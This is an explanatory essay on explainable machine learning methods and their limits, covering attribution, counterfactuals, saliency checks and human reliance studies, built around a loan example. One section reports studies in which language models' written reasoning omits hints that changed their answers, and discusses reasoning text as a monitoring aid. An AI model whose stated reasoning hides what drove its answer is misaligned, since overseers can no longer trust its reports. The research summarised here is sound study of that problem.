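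*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the reference as DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinear units. Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image as the reference for handwritten digits. They used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA. They advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. A lender could reasonably choose, for example, the average applicant, the average accepted applicant or the last applicant it accepted.

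SHAP also has to fill in values for the features outside the group $S$. A common shortcut takes these values from other people's files, as if the features were unrelated. The program may then combine the applicant's age of 22 with somebody else's 20-year credit history and run the model on a person who couldn't exist. Her shares would depend partly on the model's output for that person.

LIME's results depend on the size of the neighbourhood. If it gives all four entries in the loan table equal weight, the missed payment and the balances each get 0.25. If each change to her file divides a variant's weight by four, they each get 0.34, and as the neighbourhood shrinks further the figure approaches 0.40. The narrow version is right about changing one feature but badly wrong about changing both, because subtracting 0.40 twice from 0.60 gives a negative risk.

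Counterfactuals depend on how the program measures closeness to the original case. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then calculated what each student would have needed for an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. When they scaled each feature by how much it typically varies and used a measure that favours changing few features, the program left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

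For the Black students in the same example, the program's suggested changes also included being white. Nobody can act on that, but it shows that the network's predictions depended on race. If the researchers had kept race fixed, the advice would have been more practical but would no longer have shown this dependence. Even without such a rule, a counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the output.

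The changes that count as possible therefore depend on who is asking. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that comparing a loan with the average one may suit an investor deciding whether to fund it. But telling a 20-year-old who wants to borrow for tuition that her credit history is shorter than average would be of little use, because a short history is normal at her age.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some models no attribution method, however it is set up, can always point towards a helpful change and also stay stable when the input changes slightly. For example, a lender might accept requests below £5,000 under one scheme and above £15,000 under another. Someone who asks for £9,900 should ask for less, and someone who asks for £10,100 should ask for more. Somewhere between those amounts, the advice has to jump from less to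 more or pass through a point where there is no recommendation.

### What restriction doesn't offer

A lender can apply these methods to the model it already uses. Building a readable replacement takes time, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that it may be impossible when a decision combines the outputs of several models. A counterfactual search can treat the whole system, including the final threshold, as one function. It also explains the decision the applicant received, whereas a new readable model would explain only later decisions.

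The methods also work on image and text networks that were not built around concepts or prototypes. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels and greys out some of them at random. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on Google's Inception network, which had labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and found that the fretboard favoured the wrong label. Counterfactuals work less well on photographs, because the smallest change that makes a network relabel one is often a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, which people can barely see, let alone use as an explanation.

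Because the explanation is separate from the model, a lender can give different explanations to different people, whereas a point score is the same for everyone. The applicant could get a counterfactual limited to things she can change, the underwriter could get five past cases, and the developer could get a long list of attributions. According to Afroogh and colleagues, though, developers looking for faults have benefited most from these methods, more than the end users for whom DARPA intended them.

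Ribeiro and colleagues found one such fault in a program that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

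The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject. The program classified only 57.3% of these correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A version trained without many of the misleading words got 69.0%, although it did worse on the newsgroup posts, with 88.6%. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would therefore have picked the worse one. Testing on the web pages alone could have revealed that something was wrong, but LIME also showed which words to remove. In their better-known example, a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, the researchers had created the fault on purpose, so LIME did not discover it.

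A logistic regression on the same words would probably have exposed the header problem too, since anyone could have sorted its weights and read the largest. LIME shows a developer which words mattered in one post at a time, so she can miss a fault that doesn't affect the posts she opens. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a program that picks a small set of posts whose explanations cover as many of the important words as possible.

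## Whether an explanation matches what the model did

When LIME listed the header words "Posting" and "Host" as signs of atheism, readers could tell that something was wrong. If it had listed "faith" and "church" instead, the explanation would have sounded sensible, but the classifier might still have been relying on the headers.

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. Suppose the lender's black box refused the applicant mainly because of her postcode, but a post-hoc method gave her missed payment as the main reason. An underwriter would probably accept this unfaithful explanation, because lenders do care about missed payments. If the method had correctly given the postcode, the underwriter might have suspected a software fault.

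A faithful explanation can also be false about the world. The asthma graph showed exactly how the additive model scored pneumonia patients with asthma, yet asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that more accurate models and more faithful explanations would not solve this problem. Researchers can test whether a model's predictions match real outcomes and whether an explanation matches the model, but neither test shows whether the model reaches its predictions the way the world produces the outcomes. A lender that learns its model adds risk for a missed payment would need other evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory, to conclude that missing a payment makes people default.

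### Predicting the effect of a change

Researchers often define faithfulness loosely, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, which is hard to test. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs propose two conditions instead. The first, agreement, is that the explanation must predict what happens when somebody changes the input or a variable inside the model:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

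Here $\Delta \ell$ is the actual change in the output when the model runs again, $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change the explanation implies, and $\xi$ is a tolerance.

The refused applicant's SHAP chart implied that paying down her cards would lower the model's output by 0.25, but the real fall was 0.40. It correctly implied that fixing both problems would lower the output by 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.05, the chart is faithful about fixing both problems but unfaithful about fixing either one alone. Judging whether it is faithful therefore requires first deciding which changes matter and how much error is acceptable. A counterfactual passes this test for the change it describes, because the program found it by making that change and running the model.

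The other condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for the changed input. A credit model will produce a number for a 22-year-old with a 20-year credit history, but that number is poor evidence of how the model treats real applicants. Steerling learned to fill in blanked-out words, so blanking a word to measure its effect gives it the kind of input it was trained on. An ordinary language model may never have been trained on text with such gaps.

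Guide Labs wrote this definition alongside a model designed to meet it, and the validity condition suits that model particularly well. Other models can sometimes meet this condition too. The lender's records include many people with a missed payment and low balances, so its black box was trained on files like the one the applicant would have after paying down her cards. Photographs with grey patches over part of the subject are much rarer in training data, so validity is harder for an image network to achieve.

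### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If a simple explanation matched the black box on every input, a lender could use the explanation to make decisions and wouldn't need the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten. Rudin concludes that if nobody knows which explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them or the black box.

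Afroogh and colleagues make the same argument, writing that the second model is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown". They add that an explanation detailed enough to be faithful would be too complicated for most users, while one simple enough to follow would misrepresent the model.

The dilemma is a good argument against using a second model to stand in for the first, such as a short decision tree that imitates thousands of trees. It doesn't work against every post-hoc explanation, because an explanation can be true while leaving out nearly everything about the model. For example, "We would have accepted you if your card balances had been low" is exactly right about the applicant's file, but the lender couldn't use that sentence alone to decide other applications.

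A stand-in that is sometimes wrong can still be good enough for a particular purpose. Oh and Jin call such an explanation "faithful enough", adapting the philosopher Catherine Elgin's description of some scientific idealisations as "true enough". An underground railway map distorts the distances between stations but shows passengers where to change trains. Similarly, a credit officer who wants to know roughly how the black box treats 50,000 applicants might accept a short decision tree that matches it for 90% of them, but an applicant in the other 10% would get a false reason for her refusal.

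The lender can find out whether she is one of them by running both models on her file and comparing the outputs. This weakens Rudin's claim that nobody knows which explanations to trust. But Afroogh and colleagues report that imitations tend to be least accurate near the boundary between acceptance and refusal. Errors there may do the most harm, because that is where people are most likely to want an explanation.

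Rudin's stronger objection is that an imitation can give the same outputs as the original while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If scores follow a curve with age, a straight line will misfit some ages, and race may partly correct the error when racial groups differ in age. ProPublica's model could therefore have predicted the scores well without showing how COMPAS calculated them.

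### Image explanations and random weights

A saliency map is a copy of an image that highlights the pixels a post-hoc method credits with affecting the output. If the map highlights a bird's head and wings, people tend to assume that the network identified the bird by those parts. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption by destroying what the network had learned and checking whether the maps changed.

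"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods that produce maps meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. The test replaced the learned weights of the image network Inception v3 with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, until no learned weights remained. Maps from gradients and GradCAM changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same throughout, so they could not have shown how the trained network told one bird from another.

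Integrated Gradients, and a method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, still showed the outline of the bird after the researchers had randomised many of the model's layers. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomisation began, and somebody who looked only at the outline would have missed this. Adebayo and colleagues note that DeepLIFT is equivalent to the multiplying method in certain simple networks with a blank reference image, so DeepLIFT, which is IBM's example of traceability, may have the same weakness in those cases.

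In another test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained new networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Yet the Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit, much as a person might expect from a network that could read it.

Adebayo and colleagues compare saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that draws outlines without using a trained model. A map that outlines a bird looks like a good reason to call it a bird, so it seems plausible whatever the network did. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A user who saw only the map for the correct label would not know that the map for the wrong label looked like it.

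*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result, reporting that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A method that fails the original test can therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing the test also doesn't show that a method is faithful, since a map can change whenever the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

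### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They usually meant that the methods produced different top features, different feature rankings or opposite signs for the same feature.

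The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four data sets. One described 4,937 defendants by seven features, and the outcome to predict was a COMPAS rating of high or low risk. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on which word belonged in fewer than 10% of the top 11 places.

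The results for photographs depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that any method is unfaithful, because the methods may be measuring different things, as SHAP did when it compared the applicant with different people. But if two explanations give a feature opposite signs, a user can't tell from them whether to raise or lower it.

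One interviewee had seen two methods' explanations of the same loan refusal. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the second, it counted in the applicant's favour. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. This amounts to choosing the more plausible explanation, which would hide the error if the model had wrongly learned to favour bankrupt applicants. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A model's owner can also manipulate post-hoc explanations to make a biased model look fair.

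### What feature attributions can't determine

Always using SHAP would remove the disagreement, but the shares still wouldn't reliably show whether to raise or lower a feature, a problem Bilodeau and colleagues identified.

Suppose a model predicts risk only from card balances and gives someone at 80% of her limit a risk of 0.60. The share attributed to her balance is 0.60 minus the average prediction for all applicants, so it is +0.40 if the average is 0.20 and zero if the average is 0.60. Changing the model's predictions for people with very low balances could produce either average without changing its predictions between 70% and 90% of the limit. Those unchanged predictions are the ones that matter to an applicant who is thinking of paying off a little of her debt.

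The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that some applicants in the average lie outside the range of interest, which leaves somewhere to redraw the curve. The second is that the class of models includes the redrawn curves. Ordinary neural networks can represent these curves, but linear models can't, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere. Requiring that predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise also breaks the second assumption, because it rules out curves that go down. The lender would then know the direction of the effect without SHAP. The theorem concerns features that can take many values, so it also doesn't cover the small loan table, whose two features are yes-or-no.

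Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on any rule for reading the shares:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose a user has a rule for judging from the shares whether lowering her balances would reduce her risk. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule gives yes when the correct answer is yes, and specificity is the chance that it gives no when the correct answer is no. Each is measured on the model, among those with that correct answer, for which the rule does worst. A rule with a sensitivity of 80% can have a specificity of at most 20%. She could match that by ignoring the shares and answering yes at random 80% of the time.

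A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also looked at averages. For one family of simple curves, they proved that the share has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including credit approvals and photographs. For 20 test cases from each set, they moved a feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the shares had indicated the right direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

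People rely on such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem shows that the values alone could not establish this, though the conclusion may still be correct.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem assumes complicated models, and argues that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when just one group of features is correlated. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead of individual ones. For example, a lender might give a single attribution to this month's and last month's card balances together.

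Querying the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, can take many runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which a model responds to any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. The calculation assumes that the model's output can't change too abruptly, and it counts only responses above a chosen size. That many runs may be practical for a lender's model, but the runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

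### The reasons language models give

Suppose the lender asks a language model to assess the file, which contains a colleague's note, "I'd turn this one down". The model writes several paragraphs about the missed payment and recommends refusal. If it recommends acceptance once somebody deletes the note, the note affected the recommendation and the written explanation left it out.

Turpin and colleagues used a similar test in 2023. They added biasing cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did the same in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.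 The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so users could not treat length as a sign of honesty.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. In these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint least often for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash (39.7%) and most often for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.9%). Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

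These rates are mostly higher than the ones from 2025, but models haven't necessarily improved. Young found in related work that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. All of his models were open-weight and available by early 2026, so the results may not hold for newer or closed models.

How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Across all 12 models, it acknowledged 53.9% of the influential hints that relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user. The colleague's note in the loan file is probably closest to this type.

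A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the note.

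Checking whether the reasoning mentions a hint is also a weak test of faithfulness, because the reasoning might call the colleague's note unimportant when the note decided the case. Lanham and colleagues tested the reasoning more directly by cutting it short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably between tasks. Baker and colleagues argue that reasoning text can still be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. A reviewer can catch a problem by reading "the note tells me to refuse", but finding nothing suspicious doesn't rule one out.

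### Constrained models under the same test

A point score needs no separate explanation, because the applicant can read the same table that the lender uses. The table shows exactly how the lender calculated the score, even for a combination of features that never appeared in the lender's records. The estimated risk may still be wrong in that case.

This advantage shrinks as the model grows. If a tree sends the applicant through twelve conditions, the full path is a faithful explanation, but a clerk may tell her that "it was mainly the missed payment". That simplification can be unfaithful in the same way as an explanation from a post-hoc method.

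Neural networks with a concept layer need more conditions. Madsen and colleagues require the concepts to be part of the computation that produces the output, to have names that accurately describe them, and to account for a stated share of the prediction. They say a model can meet these conditions without people understanding every part of it.

The bird model's score is a weighted sum, so a reader can calculate exactly how it would change if a wing had a different colour. A doctor using the knee model has to change a concept's value and run the network again to learn how much that concept mattered.

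Madsen and colleagues treat concept leakage as a problem with the concept's name. A user can still correctly predict the effect of turning a leaky concept down from the arithmetic, but will misunderstand what has changed.

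## What people do when they see the model or an explanation

The lender's point score shows exactly how it produces a refusal, but an underwriter who reads it correctly may still approve the wrong loans. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists utility as a quality of explanations, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps the user achieve her goal, such as deciding more accurately. To find out whether a model or an explanation helps, researchers have to show it to people and record what they do, because inspecting the model isn't enough.

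### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated reliance

Much of the writing on explainable AI treats trust as the goal. Trust is a person's willingness to believe that a model will get things right, whereas a model is trustworthy if it does get things right often enough for the job. For example, an underwriter may trust a model that nobody should use, or distrust an excellent one.

The lender wants her to follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which is called calibrated reliance. Following the model when it is wrong is called overreliance.

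Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. Röber and colleagues cite complaints that the answers are unreliable and that people misread the questions, so they recorded how often people let an AI decide for them. This measure, which they call demonstrated trust, is better evidence about behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish following a wrong prediction from following a right one.

Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 loan files right, and an underwriter working alone gets 60% right. She accepts the model's answer on some files, and on the rest she ignores it and decides for herself. The table compares three ways of doing this.

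| How she uses the model | Answers she accepts | Wrong answers among them | Files she decides alone and gets right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70, regardless of correctness | 70 | 14 | 18 | 74 |
| Accepts 90, regardless of correctness | 90 | 18 | 6 | 78 |
| Accepts 70, avoiding most of the errors | 70 | 4 | 18 | 84 |

Say the lender adds an explanation to every output, and her acceptance rate rises from 70% to 90%. Her accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, but she can't tell right answers from wrong ones any better than before. She does better only because she accepts more outputs from a model that is more accurate than she is. She also accepts more of its errors, 18 in every 100 outputs instead of 14. If she accepted every output without reading it, she would get 80% right.

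In the last row she accepts no more answers than she did at the start, but she gets 84 files right, more than either she or the model gets right alone. Researchers can detect this kind of improvement only if they record separately what people do with right and wrong predictions.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) tested whether people use a model differently when they can read it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They preregistered their hypotheses, filing them before collecting the data so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

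Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either all eight or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Goldstein and colleagues chose the apartments and weights so that the two-fact and eight-fact models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how the model looked on the screen. Another group priced the apartments without a model.

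The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each one. Then they went through twelve new apartments, and for each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, in a neighbourhood where the average price was $1.2 million:

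| Model on the screen | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 |

The left column shows simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output from its input. Seeing the model's weights helped a lot when there were two. But people who saw eight weights made worse predictions than people who saw none, even though eight is barely more than the seven or so items that Rudin thinks people can handle.

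Being better at guessing the model's predictions didn't lead people to follow it more closely. The gap between their own estimates and the model's was about the same for the visible two-feature model as for the hidden eight-feature one. People with a model were wrong by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people without one. They would have done even better by copying the model's predictions, because its errors on these apartments were smaller than theirs.

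Participants who could see the two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their estimates showed no increase in reliance on the model, so a questionnaire alone would have been misleading. The difference in confidence did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

Goldstein and colleagues ended the experiment with two apartments that the model priced badly. One, which they invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. The researchers expected people who could see this weight to be more likely to notice the problem.

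Instead, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people whose model hid them. The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one, and estimates were worse with visible weights than with hidden weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

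A third experiment complicates this finding. Its 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Unlike the simple gap between estimates, this measure doesn't count it as influence when a person already agreed with the model.

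The visible two-feature model again had no more influence than the hidden eight-feature one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no difference either. But this time, people who could see the weights were no worse at correcting the inflated prices.

Goldstein and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change, anchoring and overload. Anchoring means people stay close to a number in front of them. In the earlier experiments, the screen still showed people's guesses at the model's prediction when they gave their own estimates. People who saw two weights had guessed the model's inflated prediction well, so the number in front of them was inflated too. People with hidden weights had wrongly assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses were lower. In the third experiment, the screen showed people their own first estimates instead.

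Overload means the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself. Overload would have mattered less in the third experiment, because everyone had already studied each apartment before seeing the model.

The fourth experiment tested these ideas on 800 people. It left out the guess about the model's prediction, used only the two-feature model and gave half the participants a message pointing out that certain apartments were unusual. Without the message, the average estimate for the 726-square-foot apartment was $1.43 million with visible weights and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the message, it was $1.27 million in both groups.

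Showing the weights therefore did harm even when no guess was on the screen, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Overload fits the results better, but the researchers didn't record what people looked at or how they reasoned. Participants may also have had sensible reasons for not following the models. The two-feature model didn't use six facts they could see, and the eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms. That weight was due to correlated features, but it could easily have looked like a mistake.

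A readable model can help a lender decide which unusual files to flag, even though the message worked equally well when the weights were hidden. The researchers knew which apartments to flag partly because they had read the model. They were looking for a fault, saw the large weight on bathrooms, and invented an apartment to exploit it. The participants had little reason to study the model that closely, since they were pricing a dozen apartments for a flat fee of $2.50 or less.

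The lender's credit officer and its underwriters may differ in the same way. The officer can spend an afternoon checking a point score for odd weights before anyone uses it, while an underwriter on her fortieth file of the day may check only the total.

### Adding an explanation to a prediction

The hidden models in these experiments came without any explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examined what happens when people get one, pooling 33 studies from 27 articles, most of which used post-hoc methods. In every study, participants chose between set options, and Haag compared the share they got right.

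Because the tasks differed, he expressed the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. People who received an AI's predictions with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help, but only 0.09 higher than people who received the predictions alone, so most of the benefit came from the predictions. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these gains would be about 5 points and 1 point.

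Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or reporting that could distort the result, such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups. Explanations added 0.28 in the studies with a high risk, 0.11 where he had some concerns and 0.05 where the risk was low. The 0.05 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14), so explanations might have a small benefit or none.

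Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attributions added 0.11, similar cases added 0.07 and counterfactuals made almost no difference, at −0.02. Only the figure for attributions was significantly above zero. The differences between the types could easily be due to chance, so they are no basis for choosing one type over another.

The gains may have been so small because the explanations didn't suit the task. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve a problem better when the form of the information matches what they have to do with it. A counterfactual suits a refused applicant, but knowing that lower card balances would have reversed the refusal may not help an underwriter judge whether it was a mistake. Haag didn't test the theory directly, but it would explain why no type of explanation stood out across so many different tasks.

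His results also can't show whether people relied on the AI more wisely, because the meta-analysis covers only accuracy. In the loan example, suppose explanations lead the underwriter to accept six more right answers and four more wrong ones. She would have been right 60% of the time on her own, so each right answer she accepts raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4, and each wrong one lowers it by 0.6. The effects cancel out (6 × 0.4 = 4 × 0.6), so her expected accuracy stays the same even though she accepts four more of the model's errors.

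### True but irrelevant detail

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model to test whether extra information could make people accept it. The model uses only race and gender, and predicts that Black male law graduates will fail the American bar exam and that all other law graduates will pass. Most people in the data passed, so the model was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

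The 83 participants saw the model's predictions for eight candidates and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and the name of the prestigious university the model came from. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's and short profiles of three similar candidates. The information was accurate, but none of it explained how the model worked.

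People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also had a higher rate of overreliance (89.3% against 75.3%). They gave the model higher trust ratings than the basic group did. In the basic group, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written answers, more than in either of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly worked out what drove the predictions, and nobody did so fully.

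The similar candidates were especially misleading. Correll and colleagues showed the candidates' real exam results, not the model's predictions. Most of the Black men in the data had passed, so participants couldn't see that the model would have predicted that all of them failed. The past files that a lender might give its underwriter have the same weakness if they record which borrowers defaulted but not what the model predicted for them.

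The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose an extreme model and misleading material, so it doesn't show that explanations usually have this effect. No group received an explanation that could have revealed the model's discrimination, such as a list of the features it used. The full model fits in one sentence, and anyone who read it would probably have seen at once that the model was discriminatory, though the researchers didn't test this.

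This makes the study a poor argument for hiding a model's workings from users. In both this experiment and the one with apartments, people who were shown more were worse at catching errors. But the weights shown with the apartments accurately described the model, while the charts about the law graduates mostly described the data. Participants would have lost nothing useful if the charts had been hidden, but hiding the weights would also have hidden the fault from anyone looking for it.

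### Counterfactuals that give a range

In the study of counterfactual ranges by Röber and colleagues, 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI. They received feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, a counterfactual range or no explanation.

When participants could see the AI's prediction, those shown ranges came closer to the true price than those shown no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation produced no significant improvement. But the differences among the three kinds weren't significant, so the advantage of ranges over single values may be due to chance.

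Participants then saw new houses without any AI output and guessed what the AI would predict. All four groups did about equally well. Seeing a range seems to have helped people judge that particular house, but the experiment found no sign that it taught them how the AI priced houses in general.

In the last part, participants chose for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. People who saw ranges chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, because every group chose the AI's estimate most of the time.

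Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges increase trust. The extra reliance probably improved accuracy too, since people tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. But the underwriter became more accurate when she went from accepting 70 answers to 90, without getting better at spotting errors. People with ranges chose the AI more often, but that alone doesn't show they knew when to choose it.

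### Readable models against black boxes

Unlike the work above, *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable models with black-box models that came with explanations, in two surveys of 168 people each. People who worked in schools saw models that predicted which students would fail. People who worked in property saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

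Each participant used one readable model and one black box, in random order. The readable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear model with its formula. The black box was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and some participants also saw SHAP charts for it. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and named the feature most important to the model overall.

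Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either question in either survey. Participants also rated the readable models as more confusing.

Each readable model had its own problems. People tended to assume that the most important feature in a decision tree was the one at the top or at one of the ends, even though the instructions explained which features mattered most. In the property survey, the 76 answers about the tree split mainly among three choices, with 30, 24 and 20 votes. For the linear model, 71 of 84 people chose the same feature. But they did poorly at predicting its output, perhaps because the formula describes the model as a whole and they had to work out the result for one house.

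Everyone, including people with a black box, received an overview of how important each feature was to the model, with darker shading for the more important features. People with a black box could therefore largely read off the answer to the question about importance. This is realistic, since a lender can produce the same overview for its own black box. But it means the surveys compared two ways of describing a model, and the shorter description did as well as the full one.

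The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Each participant answered each question once for each kind of model, so the surveys could have missed a gap of several percentage points. Bell and colleagues also say that the question about importance confused some people, who named the feature that mattered most for the single student or house they saw.

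The bigger limitation is that participants never made a decision with the model's help and never had a chance to catch its mistakes. Bell and colleagues argue that people can understand what a system does without knowing how it works, as they do with a television. That may be enough for predicting ordinary outputs, but an underwriter who needs to correct a refusal because the bank lost a payment has to know what information the model used. She may not know this even if she predicts the model's outputs well. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model's outputs were no better at using it.

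There is still little evidence on how post-hoc explanations compare with readable models. In 2026 Haag listed this as a question for future research, because so few of the experiments he could pool had tested readable models.

### Short experiments and real jobs

Goldstein and colleagues tested members of the public on a task they could forget about the same day. An underwriter who uses one model for years and may lose her job over bad loans has more reason, and more time, to learn what it gets wrong. Visible weights that overwhelm someone on the first dozen cases might become useful by the thousandth, but these experiments were too short to detect that.

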